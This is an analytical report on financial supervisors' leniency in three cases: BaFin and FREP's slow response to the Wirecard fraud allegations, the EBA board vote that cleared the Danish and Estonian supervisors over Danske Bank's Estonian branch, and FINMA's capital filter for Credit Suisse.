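The prosecutor had the powers that BaFin and FREP lacked, but depended on them for information. German law required both to notify the prosecutor when an examination raised a suspicion of crime, but both thought the threshold was high. FREP reported a case only after it had established an accounting error, because it did not want to accuse a company falsely. An allegation against Wirecard's top managers could therefore stay with FREP, which could not test it, while BaFin waited for FREP's result and the prosecutor waited to hear from either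 of them.

The reviewers did not decide whose reading of the law was right, but they found that both bodies probably lacked the powers to substantiate a suspicion, especially the power to question people outside the company. BaFin had that power in market abuse investigations but maintained that the law barred it from using it to examine accounts. It supported this position with a professor's opinion dated September 2020, three months after the collapse.

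### Allegations without an examination, 2015 to 2018

Critics had accused Wirecard of fraud and money laundering ever since its shares began trading on Germany's regulated market in 2005, according to ESMA's *Questions and Answers* (2020). In April 2015 the Financial Times began a series called "House of Wirecard" on its Alphaville blog. The newspaper pointed out that the group's accounts showed nearly equal sums owed to and by the acquiring business, but the subsidiaries' own accounts did not seem to contain the corresponding debts. It also asked why Wirecard had agreed to pay up to €340 million for a group of Indian payment firms whose main assets had been valued at €46 million a year earlier.

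In February 2016 Zatarra Research, which had never published research before, accused Wirecard of corruption, fraud and money laundering. The shares fell, making money for short sellers, who had borrowed shares and sold them in the hope of buying them back for less. In March BaFin began to investigate whether short sellers had used the report to manipulate the price.

BaFin responded to criticism of Wirecard's accounts. In April 2016 it asked FREP to put Wirecard in the group of riskier companies from which FREP drew some of its sample, and in May it forwarded a Der Spiegel article about the allegations. FREP was already examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts, which had come up by rotation, but it had left out items central to the business, including the money customers owed.

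On 29 September 2016 a whistle-blower wrote to FREP about the matching sums in the acquiring business and offered to talk, but FREP believed that confidentiality rules prevented a conversation. In October Wirecard told FREP that it had hired an outside party to investigate the Zatarra allegations. The interim report, which provisionally cleared Wirecard's staff, reached FREP on 1 December. FREP closed its examination the same day and found no error.

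In February 2017, the German business monthly Manager Magazin reported that it could not explain €250 million in Wirecard's accounts. BaFin sent the article to FREP and indicated that it might request an examination if FREP had not already dealt with the points. FREP asked Wirecard, which sent a press release, two short analyst studies and a breakdown of the sums, and reminded FREP that short sellers were attacking the company. FREP noted in an internal paper that the €250 million remained unexplained, but decided that it had no sufficiently concrete sign of an infringement. BaFin agreed in March. It reasoned in one memo that accounts can fail to explain a business clearly without breaking the rules.

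Neither BaFin nor FREP had Wirecard's 2015, 2016 or 2017 accounts examined at the time. FREP told ESMA that it was still busy with the 2014 accounts when the 2015 ones were due for selection, and that it knew of no new allegations after February 2017. FREP monitored five German publications, and BaFin's daily press digest also concentrated on German newspapers. In January 2018 FT Alphaville reported that a fund in Mauritius had bought the main company in Wirecard's Indian acquisition for $37 million, six weeks before selling it to Wirecard as part of a $326 million package.

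FREP also argued that it had covered Wirecard intensively, with four full examinations scheduled in 15 years and one more prompted by specific concerns. But its rules called for examining every company in the main share indices about every four to five years, so four in 15 years was close to the ordinary rate.

### The short-selling ban and the complaint

Between 30 January and 7 February 2019, the Financial Times reported that lawyers hired by Wirecard in Singapore had found evidence of forged and backdated contracts at its Asian subsidiaries. Wirecard's share price fell sharply. On 1 February, BaFin began to investigate whether short sellers had manipulated the market in connection with the articles. On 15 February, however, BaFin's accounting team relied on the same articles to ask FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018, and described the newspaper as a source that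 appeared trustworthy.

Three days later BaFin banned new short positions in Wirecard's shares for two months. European rules allow such a ban when there is a serious threat to financial stability or market confidence. A ban may stop a panic, but it also suggests that the authorities see short sellers as the danger, and it removes a reward for investors who look for fraud. ESMA issued a positive opinion on the ban. The peer review did not cover short selling, so ESMA's reviewers did not revisit that opinion.

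On 10 April BaFin filed a criminal complaint with prosecutors in Munich against the two journalists and several market participants, on suspicion of market manipulation. (The prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020.) BaFin did not dispute in the complaint that the reports were true, as ESMA's reviewers pointed out. But FREP cited the complaint as one reason to doubt the newspaper's next articles, along with thin German coverage, a calm share price and an announced €900 million investment from the Japanese group SoftBank. The complaint thus weakened the examination that BaFin had requested from FREP.

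### The slow widening of the examination

The articles that FREP doubted were about Wirecard's partners. On 29 March 2019 the Financial Times questioned whether the partners' customers and revenue existed, and in April it published the 95% figure. The day after the April article, Wirecard released its 2018 accounts with EY's unqualified approval. BaFin's market abuse and accounting teams told the reviewers that they had not known of the articles at the time. The examination remained focused on Singapore, where the transactions in question came to €37 million, which FREP did not consider material for a company of Wirecard's size.

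FREP sent questions in April and June, gave Wirecard extra time to answer and replaced its own examination team over the summer. On 15 October the newspaper published internal documents listing 34 clients whose payments had supposedly gone through the Dubai partner. Eight had stopped trading by then, and 15 said they had never heard of the partner. Two weeks later FREP and BaFin extended the examination to the partner business, seven months after the newspaper had first questioned whether that business existed.

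Wirecard had meanwhile hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate, and FREP suspended its own work to wait for the result. FREP did not ask for KPMG's terms of engagement until mid-December and received them on 21 January 2020. It had no contact with EY during the examination and did not take up Wirecard's offer of a meeting with management.

KPMG's report came out on 28 April 2020. Wirecard had not been able to show KPMG bank statements for about €1 billion that trustees were supposed to hold. ESMA's reviewers considered this a clear indication that the money might not exist. BaFin also saw red flags, but thought bad bookkeeping could still explain them. It asked FREP for a progress report, the first time it had done so during an examination, and concluded twice in May that it had no substantial doubts about FREP's work. FREP planned to send Wirecard a provisional finding of error in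 July.

BaFin was quicker to use its market-abuse powers. On 29 April it began investigating whether Wirecard had misled investors about KPMG's findings, and on 2 June it filed a criminal complaint against the company. The next day it opened an inquiry into possible insider trading by the chief executive, Markus Braun. On 16 June EY reported that the banks named as holding the €1.9 billion had said the confirmations Wirecard submitted were forgeries. BaFin notified the prosecutor of suspected accounting crimes two days later.

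### ESMA's grades

The reviewers used a four-grade scale. "Largely meeting expectations" means only minor deficiencies, while "partially meeting expectations" means severe deficiencies that left some material risks unaddressed. The reviewers did not give either body the lowest grade, "not meeting expectations", on anything.

| Guideline | BaFin | FREP |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Fully | Fully |
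| Independence | Partially | Fully |
| Choosing companies to examine, 2015–2018 | Largely | Partially |
| Choosing companies to examine, 2019–2020 | Fully | Fully |
| Examination procedures, 2015–2018 | Not applicable | Partially |
| Examination procedures, 2019–2020 | Largely | Largely |
| Materiality (which errors are big enough to matter), 2015–2018 | Not applicable | Partially |
| Materiality, 2019–2020 | Largely | Largely |
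| Follow-up on decisions | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Sharing new accounting questions with other supervisors | Fully | Fully |

ESMA's reviewers gave the top grade for resources because both bodies had enough skilled people for their regular work, but they noted that neither could expand quickly in an emergency. BaFin told them that essentially one FREP examiner had handled the Wirecard procedure and that FREP's capacity probably allowed nothing else. KPMG reportedly put up to 40 people on its investigation for six months at a cost of €10 million, more than FREP's annual budget of about €6 million.

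BaFin received a low mark for independence because of its dealings with the Finance Ministry and its controls over staff. It sent the ministry at least 17 reports on Wirecard, three in 2016 and the rest in 2019 and 2020. Some described actions BaFin had not yet taken, which the reviewers considered inappropriate. BaFin acknowledged that the volume of reporting was unprecedented. The reviewers saw no concrete evidence that the ministry had influenced BaFin, but they lacked a full record of phone calls between the two. They concluded that the ministry could have intervened if it had disliked a planned step.

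Some members of BaFin's market abuse team traded Wirecard shares or derivatives between 2018 and mid-2020. BaFin said that only a very small proportion of the team's staff with access to inside information had done so, and that a superior had checked each trade. It began further inquiries. None of the accounting staff had traded, but BaFin did not know what shares its employees held. The trades show that BaFin's controls were weak, but not which way the traders hoped the price would move or whether they had any say in the Wirecard decisions.

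The reviewers warned that they could not fully rule out hindsight, and Maijoor cautioned against drawing conclusions about German supervision in general from a single case. But the reviewers criticised their fellow supervisors, and ESMA's board adopted the report. In 2019, by contrast, national supervisors had voted down a finding against two of their own over Danske Bank's Estonian branch. Maijoor credited new rules that put a senior ESMA official in charge of peer reviews.

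### Did BaFin protect Wirecard?

There is some evidence that politicians had a motive. According to the 2025 German newspaper article *Über fünf Jahre in U-Haft* in nd-aktuell, politicians saw Wirecard as a rival to the American technology giants, and Angela Merkel, then chancellor, reportedly promoted the company to the Chinese government on a visit to Beijing. BaFin's senior executives held eight-year contracts with the Finance Ministry, which had to agree to any renewal, so they had reason to care whether the ministry wanted Wirecard to succeed.

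The handling of the accounts does not fit this explanation well. FREP had no such ties to the ministry, and the reviewers found no sign that the government, Wirecard or EY had influenced it. Yet they rated it lower than BaFin for choosing and examining Wirecard's accounts. In 2016 and 2017 BaFin passed allegations to FREP, which dismissed them. A supervisor trying to shield a champion could have kept the articles to itself. BaFin's mistake in those years was to accept FREP's reassurances, which rested largely on what Wirecard had told FREP.

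The claim that BaFin misread its powers explains part of what happened in 2019 and 2020. BaFin thought that it could not take over from FREP, and that its accounting team could not use the powers its market abuse team had. The second belief may account for some of the apparent bias, because the law made it easier to investigate people who had traded on the allegations than to check whether the allegations were true. But BaFin already had the power to request an examination of the 2016 or 2017 accounts, to ask FREP in March 2019 to look at the partners, and to investigate Wirecard for misleading investors. It used that last power in April 2020, and ESMA's timeline of key events records no such investigation before then.

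Both authorities gave foreign critics less weight than the evidence deserved, though for FREP this began with which newspapers it read. FREP knew of the Alphaville posts by 2016 at the latest, when the whistle-blower referred to them, but left no record of analysing them. In the spring of 2019 it treated sparse German coverage as a reason to doubt the Financial Times. The reviewers later checked ten German articles from that period and found that they did mention the allegations. BaFin's attitude is harder to judge, because its accounting team trusted the Financial Times in February 2019, yet BaFin reported two of the newspaper's journalists to the prosecutor in April. The reviewers found that information did not flow well between BaFin's departments, so it is plausible that the two teams acted without consulting each other. Suspicion of short sellers would also explain the short-selling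 ban and the complaint against the journalists, since BaFin had been investigating short sellers over Wirecard since 2016.

BaFin knew of the allegations from 2016 but apparently did not know that they were true. It could have acted earlier through FREP, though probably not on its own. The reviewers looked at no other company, so whether BaFin was softer on Wirecard remains an open question. The record supports misplaced trust and poor coordination as explanations better than deliberate protection. The evidence for this is stronger for BaFin's handling of the accounts than for the short-selling ban and the criminal complaint, which the reviewers did not assess.

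Wirecard tried to steer its examiners, for instance by reminding FREP about short sellers, but mainly it deceived them, which falls some way short of capture in Carpenter and Moss's strict sense. It also deceived bodies with no stake in a German champion. EY passed the accounts, SoftBank agreed to invest and ESMA backed the short-selling ban. The people who were not fooled had internal documents from whistle-blowers and visited the partners' supposed offices in Dubai and the Philippines to see whether anyone was there.

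A committee of inquiry in the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, had a wider remit than ESMA and could question ministers. When it reported in June 2021, the parties disagreed about how much political responsibility lay with Olaf Scholz, the finance minister.

### The reform and the trial

In 2021 parliament abolished the two-tier system, and since January 2022 BaFin alone has examined listed companies' accounts. It can now demand information from third parties and search premises in accounting cases, much as the reviewers had recommended. Its employees also face tight limits on share trading. ESMA had planned a follow-up review two years after its report, covering the recommendations that still applied to the new system.

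The reform makes clear who should pursue fraud. It does less to limit the finance ministry's influence, since BaFin still reports to the ministry, and the new powers don't require BaFin to take critics' allegations seriously any sooner.

Braun and two other former managers have been on trial in Munich since December 2022. Prosecutors accuse them of inventing revenue for years to deceive the banks that lent to Wirecard, and put the damage at €3 billion. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran the business in Dubai, has confirmed the main charges. The former chief accountant denies being an accomplice. Braun denies all the charges. He says that Jan Marsalek and others diverted the profits of a real business without his knowledge. Marsalek, a former board member, has been a fugitive since 2020. In September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said that the court had found no indication that the partner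 business existed, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026).

No document has emerged that proves Braun's involvement beyond doubt, as finanzen.at's *ROUNDUP* (2026) reported in November, and the chat messages on his phone are missing. The same report puts the missing money at €1.7 billion, of which the insolvency administrator has found no trace. All the defendants accept that a large fraud took place, so the verdict will settle who committed it and will matter little for judging the supervisors. The court plans to deliver the verdict on 14 January 2027, though finanzen.at's *Wirecard* (2026) reported on 3 December that further delays were possible.

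## Danske Bank's Estonian branch and the vote that cleared two supervisors

In April 2019, fourteen months before Wirecard collapsed, the heads of the EU's national banking supervisors voted on whether two of their own authorities had broken European law. The two authorities supervised Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, whose Tallinn branch had handled about €200 billion of payments for foreign customers between 2007 and 2015. Thirteen authorities, including both of the accused, voted against finding a breach, and one voted in favour.

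### Eight years of warnings

Danske bought the Finnish bank Sampo in January 2007 and with it an Estonian subsidiary, which it turned into a branch in 2008. The subsidiary already had about 3,500 customers from outside the Baltic states ("non-residents"), most of them from Russia and other former Soviet countries. Such customers bring a higher risk of money laundering. The most detailed public account of what the supervisors did is Danish FSA (2019), a report by Denmark's financial supervisor on its own conduct, written at its minister's request. According to that report, by 2013 the non-resident business earned 99% of the branch's profit before loan losses.

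The €200 billion is the total of these customers' payments, and nobody has established how much of it was criminal. A Copenhagen law firm that Danske hired examined 6,200 of some 15,000 customers and found the vast majority suspicious, according to ACAMS's *Danske Bank alleges former staff knowingly assisted money launderers*. The firm expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious too. Just under a quarter of the incoming money came from Russia.

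European law divided supervision differently here than it had for Icesave's solvency. The host supervisor, Estonia's Finantsinspektsioon, was responsible for checking that the branch followed the money-laundering rules. The Danish FSA, as home supervisor, supervised the group's finances and overall management.

The first outside warning came in June 2007, when Russia's central bank told the Danish FSA, Danske's home supervisor, about suspicious Russian customers in Tallinn. The Danish FSA asked Danske's head of legal affairs and its chief auditor, who both said there was no problem, and it passed their answer on to Estonia. Finantsinspektsioon, the Estonian supervisor, had inspected the subsidiary that spring and ordered it to check new non-resident customers more carefully. When its inspectors returned in 2009, they concluded that the bank had done so.

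In January 2012 Finantsinspektsioon told the Danish FSA that it was worried about the number of non-resident customers. The Danish FSA asked Danske about this, demanded a fuller reply when the first lacked detail, and then provisionally concluded that the bank's controls were satisfactory. In March 2013 Finantsinspektsioon wrote again and included the Russian central bank's list of suspicious customers. Danske's acting head of legal affairs referred the Danish FSA to the description the bank had sent the year before. Finantsinspektsioon checked the listed customers itself, found no significant breaches and saw no need for immediate action, but it remained concerned.

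The Estonian supervisor twice sent questions to the Danish FSA, which asked the bank and passed the bank's own account back to Estonia. The Danish FSA also relied on Estonia's inspections. Each authority could cite the other's work as a reason for confidence, although much of what they knew came from Danske. In its report, the Danish FSA blames Danske for giving inaccurate information and branch employees for hiding violations from both the supervisors and head office.

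People inside the banking system supplied better evidence. In July 2013 one of the two banks that processed the branch's international payments said it wanted to stop because of the money-laundering risk. In December the head of the branch's markets department warned a member of Danske's executive board, and internal auditors and outside consultants largely confirmed his account. Danske did not tell the Danish FSA until January 2015. By then Finantsinspektsioon had inspected the branch twice in 2014 and found that it was not following its written procedures. Its orders in 2015 helped force the closure of the non-resident department, which Danske completed in January 2016.

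### Who could have inspected the branch

The two supervisors later publicly disputed what had happened in 2014. The Danish FSA says it had repeatedly suggested an inspection and offered to involve the Estonians, who then inspected without asking it to attend. Finantsinspektsioon (2019) cited a list of letters in reply. It said it had told the Danish FSA about the first inspection in February 2014 and asked for comments, and the Danish FSA had thanked it and hoped to receive a summary. A letter in April about the second inspection apparently got no reply. Finantsinspektsioon added that European law had always allowed a home supervisor to inspect its bank's foreign branches after informing the host supervisor.

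In its *Comment re. Estonia* (2019), the Danish FSA replied that the division of work was clear and that Estonia had never objected to it. The two authorities had published a joint statement in May 2018 that made the host regulator responsible for money-laundering checks. But Danish inspectors had visited the branch in 2009 and 2011 to examine its lending, so they had access to the branch and knew its business. The Danish FSA also had a duty to supervise the group's overall management, and its 2018 reprimands concerned how Danske's managers had handled Estonia.

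The Danish FSA once vouched for Danske to a foreign authority. In 2012 Danske wanted to open a branch in New York, and the Federal Reserve was concerned about orders the Danish FSA had issued over weak anti-money-laundering controls in Denmark. That November the Danish FSA, relying on what Danske had told it, confirmed in writing that the bank had complied, and prepared an English version for Danske to pass to the Federal Reserve. An inspection in 2015 found that Danske had not complied with several of the orders. The Danish FSA then reported the bank to the police, and Danske accepted a fine of 12.5 million kroner in 2017.

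The police report and the decision of May 2018 are both hard to reconcile with the view that the Danish FSA simply protected Danske. In that decision, the FSA issued eight orders and eight reprimands and said that Danske should hold at least 5 billion kroner more capital. The FSA's chairman from 2016 to 2018 had been a Danske executive responsible for compliance. He stood aside from the case, and the decision criticised him. However, the FSA did not report Danske to the police over Estonia in 2018, because it thought a conviction unlikely, and did not try to remove the bank's managers, because it saw no basis for dismissals.

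The Danish FSA had warnings from 2007 but probably did not know the scale of the problem. It could have done more than forward the bank's letters. It is unknown whether it would have been stricter with a foreign or smaller bank. Misplaced trust and a convenient division of labour explain most of its conduct, and the Estonian record supports that reading. The bank was Danish, so Finantsinspektsioon had no national champion to protect, yet it took until 2014 to discover how badly the branch was run.

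### The investigation and the draft

The European Banking Authority (EBA) can investigate whether a national authority has broken EU law, though it does not supervise banks directly. A panel of the EBA's chair and six members of its Board of Supervisors, all from countries not involved, can propose a recommendation. The board, made up of the heads of the national authorities, then adopts or rejects it by simple majority. A recommendation sets out what the authority should correct and carries no fine.

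In September 2018 the European Commission asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) to investigate, and the EBA opened a formal investigation in February 2019. Few supervisors seem to have wanted to serve on the panel. According to the minutes of the board's February meeting, a call for panel members "did not generate any interest", and the agency had to find them another way (European Banking Authority, 2019).

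The panel nevertheless produced a draft that identified four breaches between 2007 and 2014, and newspapers obtained it. According to Agence Europe's *Inaction of European Banking Authority in Danske Bank case under fire*, the draft found that the two authorities had failed to cooperate properly, that each had breached European money-laundering rules, and that the Danish FSA had also breached the banking directives.

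### Who voted

The board met in Paris on 16 April 2019 and rejected the draft. The EBA kept the individual votes secret until October 2021, when it released them in response to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU bodies. MLex's *Danske laundering probe saw Danish, Estonian supervisors vote on their own case* (2021) reported the result.

| Vote | National authorities |
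|---|---|
| For the draft | France |
| Against | Belgium, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Slovakia, Sweden |
| Abstained or absent | 14 others |

Vixio's *Estonia And Denmark Regulators Helped Vote Down EBA’s Proposal* (2021) reported 12 abstentions, including those of Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom, which would mean two authorities were absent.

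The draft would still have lost by eleven to one without the Danish and Estonian votes, but what the two members said may have had more influence. According to the European Banking Authority's *Board of Supervisors meeting* (2019), the two accused members spoke straight after the interim chair presented the case, and argued that the facts did not support the conclusions. At the same two-day meeting, the board approved Jesper Berg, the head of the Danish FSA, for a second term on the EBA's Management Board.

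The board also rejected its own panel's proposal. Six board members had sat on the panel, so at least five of them did not vote for the draft. Some panel members complained at the meeting that the timetable was short and questioned how far the panel had been involved in assessing the Danish and Estonian replies. Those who did not vote for the draft may have changed their minds for good reasons, or found it easier to propose a finding in a small group than to support it in front of the colleagues accused in it.

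### The board's reasons

Many members acknowledged that supervision had failed, at least in hindsight, but denied that the failings broke the law. In the European Banking Authority's *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law* (2019), a letter to the Commission, the interim chair reported two main reasons. Members doubted that the agency should use the breach-of-law procedure for periods governed by older versions of the money-laundering directive. Many also thought that the duties were not "clear and unconditional", meaning that the directives did not define them precisely enough to show that a supervisor had failed to meet them.

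According to the minutes, members also feared that the draft applied current standards to past conduct and relied too heavily on information from a country outside the EU. Many thought that the two authorities had cooperated well. Some would have preferred a peer review or a report on lessons learned, which could criticise a supervisor without accusing it of breaking the law. The one member who supported the draft replied that the procedure was not a criminal trial and was meant to identify poor supervision and recommend improvements.

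The objection about legal clarity has some substance. The directives left much to national law, and the EU's auditors later recommended replacing them with directly binding rules where possible. The objection about age is weaker, because a procedure that cannot consider old failures will miss most of those a bank has managed to hide. The events at the Estonian branch ended in 2014, but the scale of the payments became public only in 2017 and 2018.

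The Danish FSA (2019) defended the outcome in a statement that May, arguing that the board had rejected the draft because it did not sufficiently take into account documents from Denmark and Estonia. It agreed that it could have supervised Danske differently, but said that the vote had followed the rules and that neither country's vote was decisive. Berg later told MLex that countries take part in decisions close to their own interests in most EU bodies, and that the size of the majority proved there had been no case. But a large majority is weak evidence that there was no case if those voting had their own reasons to reject the draft.

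Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU commissioner for financial services, regretted that the European Banking Authority had not acted and said its new powers would work only if it changed how it made decisions. Pervenche Berès, a French member of the European Parliament who had steered the reform of the EU's financial agencies, said the supervisors "wanted to bury the scandal and protect each other". Her German colleague Sven Giegold called it grotesque that the accused could vote on whether to clear themselves. Both members asked the Commission to open infringement proceedings against Denmark and Estonia.

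### Attempts to influence the panel

The European Court of Auditors, which checks how EU bodies perform, examined the procedure in a June 2021 report. It described the case without naming the bank and reported written evidence that people had tried to lobby panel members while they were considering the draft. EU law forbade national authorities from trying to influence board members, but the EBA's detailed rules for investigations did not say whether panel members could accept approaches from colleagues. The EBA replied that, when necessary, it had advised panel members not to accept such approaches.

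The auditors praised the EBA's staff for a thorough investigation but blamed the agency's decision-making process. They concluded that national supervisors were too dominant in that process. They did not show that the lobbying changed any vote, and their report does not identify the lobbyists.

The auditors also reported that the Commission had asked for two further money-laundering investigations, which the EBA declined after delays of 13 and 26 months, citing the outcome of the earlier case. By 2021 the EBA had found only one breach of EU law in money-laundering supervision since it gained the power to do so in 2010, and it had never opened such an investigation on its own initiative.

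### Why supervisors may protect one another

Outside review is the usual remedy for a lenient home supervisor, but reviewers who are themselves national supervisors have their own reasons for leniency. Any precedent they set may count against them when one of their own banks fails. They also need their colleagues' votes on other subjects, while the public, which would gain from a stricter verdict, could not see in 2019 how each supervisor had voted. Even supervisors from countries where Danske barely operated could share these motives.

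According to the minutes, members remarked that other supervisors could also face criticism where banks had failed or broken the rules on a large scale. They may have been asking for consistency, or worrying about which supervisor would be criticized next.

The European Banking Authority's (EBA) best counterexample is Pilatus Bank in Malta, where the same board found a breach in July 2018. In the *EBA Reply to Complaint 615/2021/MAS* (2021), the EBA's chair, José Manuel Campa, cited that decision as proof that the board was willing to act. But the EBA also told the Ombudsman that the body at fault was Malta's financial intelligence unit, whereas a different authority held Malta's seat on the board. The board therefore found a breach by a body that had no seat on it, while in the Danske case it cleared two of its own members. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the legal merits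 may have differed. ESMA's more critical review of Germany in 2020 also shows that supervisors can be frank about one another, though that review did not have to accuse anyone of breaking the law.

In his letter, Campa opposed publishing individual votes because board members feared that publication would bring more pressure from their national financial sectors. The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, was concerned that independent supervisors might be unable to withstand such pressure, and thought secrecy would make undue influence more likely.

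### New rules and a new authority

In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Banking Authority's refusal to grant public access*, published in February 2022, O'Reilly concluded that the Danish, Estonian and Maltese members should not have voted. The EBA answered that its founding law had not allowed it to exclude them, and that the Commission had given the same advice when the agency was set up. O'Reilly pointed out that the EBA's own rules had barred members with a "material" conflict of interest from voting, and saw no good reason to treat an institutional conflict differently.

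Since January 2020 the law has required board members with a conflict of interest to stay out of both the discussion and the vote. The EBA's policy applies this to anyone employed by an authority in the same country as the one under investigation, which would have covered Malta too, and the agency extended the rule to its panels. In 2021 the auditors still thought the main weakness remained, because the other national supervisors continued to decide. The new rules would have kept Denmark and Estonia out of the discussion and the vote, but the eleven other votes against would still have been valid.

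The larger change came in 2024, when an EU regulation created the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA). It began work in Frankfurt in July 2025 and has taken over the EBA's role in money-laundering supervision. From 2028 it is due to directly supervise about 40 high-risk cross-border financial groups. An executive board of a chair and five full-time members, who must be independent of their governments, will make the decisions about those groups. Berès had wanted something similar for the EBA, but governments had refused.

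As of 2026, AMLA has not begun to supervise any bank directly, so there is no record to show whether it is stricter. National supervisors sit on its general board and will continue to supervise every firm it does not select. A branch like Danske's would come under AMLA's direct supervision only if AMLA had already judged the group risky enough to select. In 2012, the Danish FSA and Finantsinspektsioon both had doubts about the Tallinn branch, but neither had found grounds to act.

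## Credit Suisse and HSBC, where leniency was justified by financial stability

Danske's supervisors could say that the bank had misled them. Switzerland's supervisor had less of an excuse with Credit Suisse, because it inspected the bank constantly, objected to much of what it found, and had itself granted the relief that hid the bank's shortage of capital. American prosecutors knew even more about HSBC, the London-based bank that admitted in 2012 to breaking money laundering and sanctions laws. They settled without a conviction after British officials warned of a global financial disaster.

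### An active supervisor

In March 2023 customers were withdrawing money from Credit Suisse so fast that it needed emergency loans from the central bank, and on 19 March the Swiss authorities arranged its takeover by UBS, its larger rival. The Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) held 79 hearings, analysed more than 30,000 pages and mainly blamed the bank's directors and executives. Between 2010 and 2022 Credit Suisse paid about 15 billion francs in fines, settlements and damages and lost 33.7 billion in total, yet awarded 39.8 billion in variable pay.

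The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), Credit Suisse's home supervisor, sent the bank an assessment letter every year. From 2015 at the latest, it asked the bank to report important developments unprompted, but the bank did not. FINMA doubted the bank's strategy and pay policy and pointed out gaps in its controls against money laundering. It also worried that the bank was building up capital by issuing shares and borrowing from other group companies instead of earning it.

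FINMA published its own review, *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), nine months after the takeover. According to Swissinfo, it counted 43 preliminary investigations since 2012, nine reprimands, 16 criminal complaints, and 11 completed enforcement proceedings against the bank and three against individuals. Between 2018 and 2022 FINMA carried out 108 on-site inspections and found 382 points that required action. It rated 113 of them high or critical, Banking Dive reported.

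The parliamentary committee agreed that FINMA had supervised Credit Suisse intensively, but found that the bank had made hardly any progress. FINMA had to repeat some demands for years and seldom issued a formal order, which is easier to enforce than a letter. Under Swiss law, a bank's managers must also guarantee proper business conduct, and the committee regretted that FINMA had not withdrawn its recognition of that guarantee. A supervisor can carry out 108 inspections, as FINMA did, and still be lenient if it does not act firmly on the findings.

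### How the filter worked

The clearest example is the regulatory filter, a concession that FINMA granted in October 2017 to Credit Suisse AG, the parent bank that owned the group's subsidiaries. A parent's stakes in its subsidiaries are assets, so writing them down reduces its capital.

Credit Suisse had valued its stakes as one portfolio, so gains on some hid losses on others. A change in Swiss accounting rules would require it to value each stake separately, at the lower of its purchase price and its current value. FINMA let the bank add the resulting write-downs back to its capital when calculating whether it met FINMA's requirements.

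Suppose a parent bank paid 50 million francs for a subsidiary, Alpha, that is now worth 65 million, and 40 million for another, Beta, that is now worth 30 million. The parent also has 20 million in other assets, and capital of 24 million. Supervisors compare capital with risk-weighted assets, meaning each asset is multiplied by a weight that determines how much capital the bank must hold against it. If the stakes are valued at their purchase price and weighted at 200%, and the other assets are weighted at 100%, the weighted assets come to 200 million and the capital ratio is 12%.

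The stakes cost 90 million and are together worth 95 million, so if the bank values them as a portfolio, it writes nothing down. If it values them separately, it writes Beta down by 10 million and cannot count Alpha's gain. Its capital falls to 14 million and its weighted assets to 180 million, which lowers the ratio to 7.8%. With the filter, the bank adds the 10 million back to its capital and also counts it as an asset with a weight of 200%, which restores the ratio to 12%.

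FINMA let the bank add back losses only up to the amount of the hidden gains on its other stakes. The table shows what happens as the subsidiaries lose value.

| Alpha is worth | Beta is worth | Ratio without the filter | Ratio with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 30 million | 7.8% | 12% |
| 65 million | 25 million | 5.3% | 12% |
| 57 million | 25 million | 5.3% | 8.7% |

When Beta loses another 5 million, the reported ratio does not move. When Alpha then falls to 57 million, its hidden gain shrinks to 7 million. The bank can now add back only 7 million of Beta's 15 million loss, so the reported ratio suddenly drops. The filter hides losses as long as there are enough gains to cover them, but stops working when the whole group does badly.

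Something similar happened at Credit Suisse, according to *Auswirkungen des regulatorischen Filters auf die Credit Suisse*, an expert report for the committee by the economist Urs Birchler (2024). He calculated that the parent's stakes had a book value of 87 billion francs at the end of 2019, and that the filter spared it a capital reduction of about 15 billion. When FINMA designed the filter, it had expected an effect of about 8 billion. Without the filter, the parent's capital ratio would have been 10% at the end of 2019, three percentage points lower than the bank reported, and 5% in the third quarter of 2022, well below the minimum. The filter's share of the reported capital rose to as much as half. By 2022 continuing losses had used up most of the hidden gains, and the bank's reported position worsened quickly.

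Credit Suisse disclosed the filter every quarter, but Birchler noted that the bank placed the figure inconspicuously in the text of its reports and did not explain how it had calculated it. FINMA had an outside auditor check the valuations, and the auditor found at the end of 2019 and again in mid-2021 that the bank had substantially overestimated the value of its stakes. FINMA limited what the bank could count each time, but this affected the filter only indirectly.

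### Why FINMA granted it

The old rules required the parent companies of the two big Swiss banks, Credit Suisse and UBS, to deduct their stakes in subsidiaries from their capital, but also obliged FINMA to grant exemptions in certain circumstances. FINMA told the committee that these exemptions were opaque and unacceptable. It announced that it would replace the deduction with risk weights for both banks (FINMA, 2017). According to FINMA, Credit Suisse would agree to the change only if it received the filter, and the government would abolish the old exemptions only if Credit Suisse agreed.

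The Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee found no evidence for this account and could not fully establish why FINMA had granted the filter. If the account is true, the bank negotiated over how its supervisor would apply the rules to it. The Swiss National Bank, the country's central bank, criticized the filter when FINMA consulted it in 2017, because it thought FINMA was passing up a chance to make capital requirements stricter.

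Birchler pointed out that the filter relaxed the rules that would otherwise have applied, but only preserved the result of the earlier portfolio valuation. In the example, valuing Alpha and Beta together gives the same ratios as the filter in all three rows. FINMA could therefore argue that it had not weakened the existing requirements. But the new accounting rule would have exposed losses that the old one concealed, and FINMA kept them from affecting the bank's required capital.

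The committee concluded that the filter was lawful but questioned its usefulness. Without it, Credit Suisse would have narrowly missed its capital requirements in 2021 and missed them by a wide margin in 2022. The committee did not find that misconduct by the authorities had caused the crisis. Birchler thought it hardly possible to judge whether, without the filter, the bank would have had to raise capital sooner and so would have survived. Clients left because they had lost confidence in Credit Suisse after repeated scandals and management errors, as FINMA (2023) explained, and more capital might not have kept them.

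### Did FINMA lack the power to act?

In its review, FINMA maintained that it had "exhausted its options and legal powers". FINMA could not fine banks and had little freedom to publish its enforcement decisions, and Switzerland had no regime that made named senior managers answerable for particular failings. The committee supported giving FINMA more powers. FINMA (2024) welcomed that recommendation and said it understood the criticism of how it had implemented the filter. In its annual report for 2024, it accepted the criticism that the filter had no limit in time or amount.

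The defence is reasonable for the scandals, where a fine might have achieved more than another letter, but it does not apply to the filter, which FINMA created by its own order and could have limited from the start.

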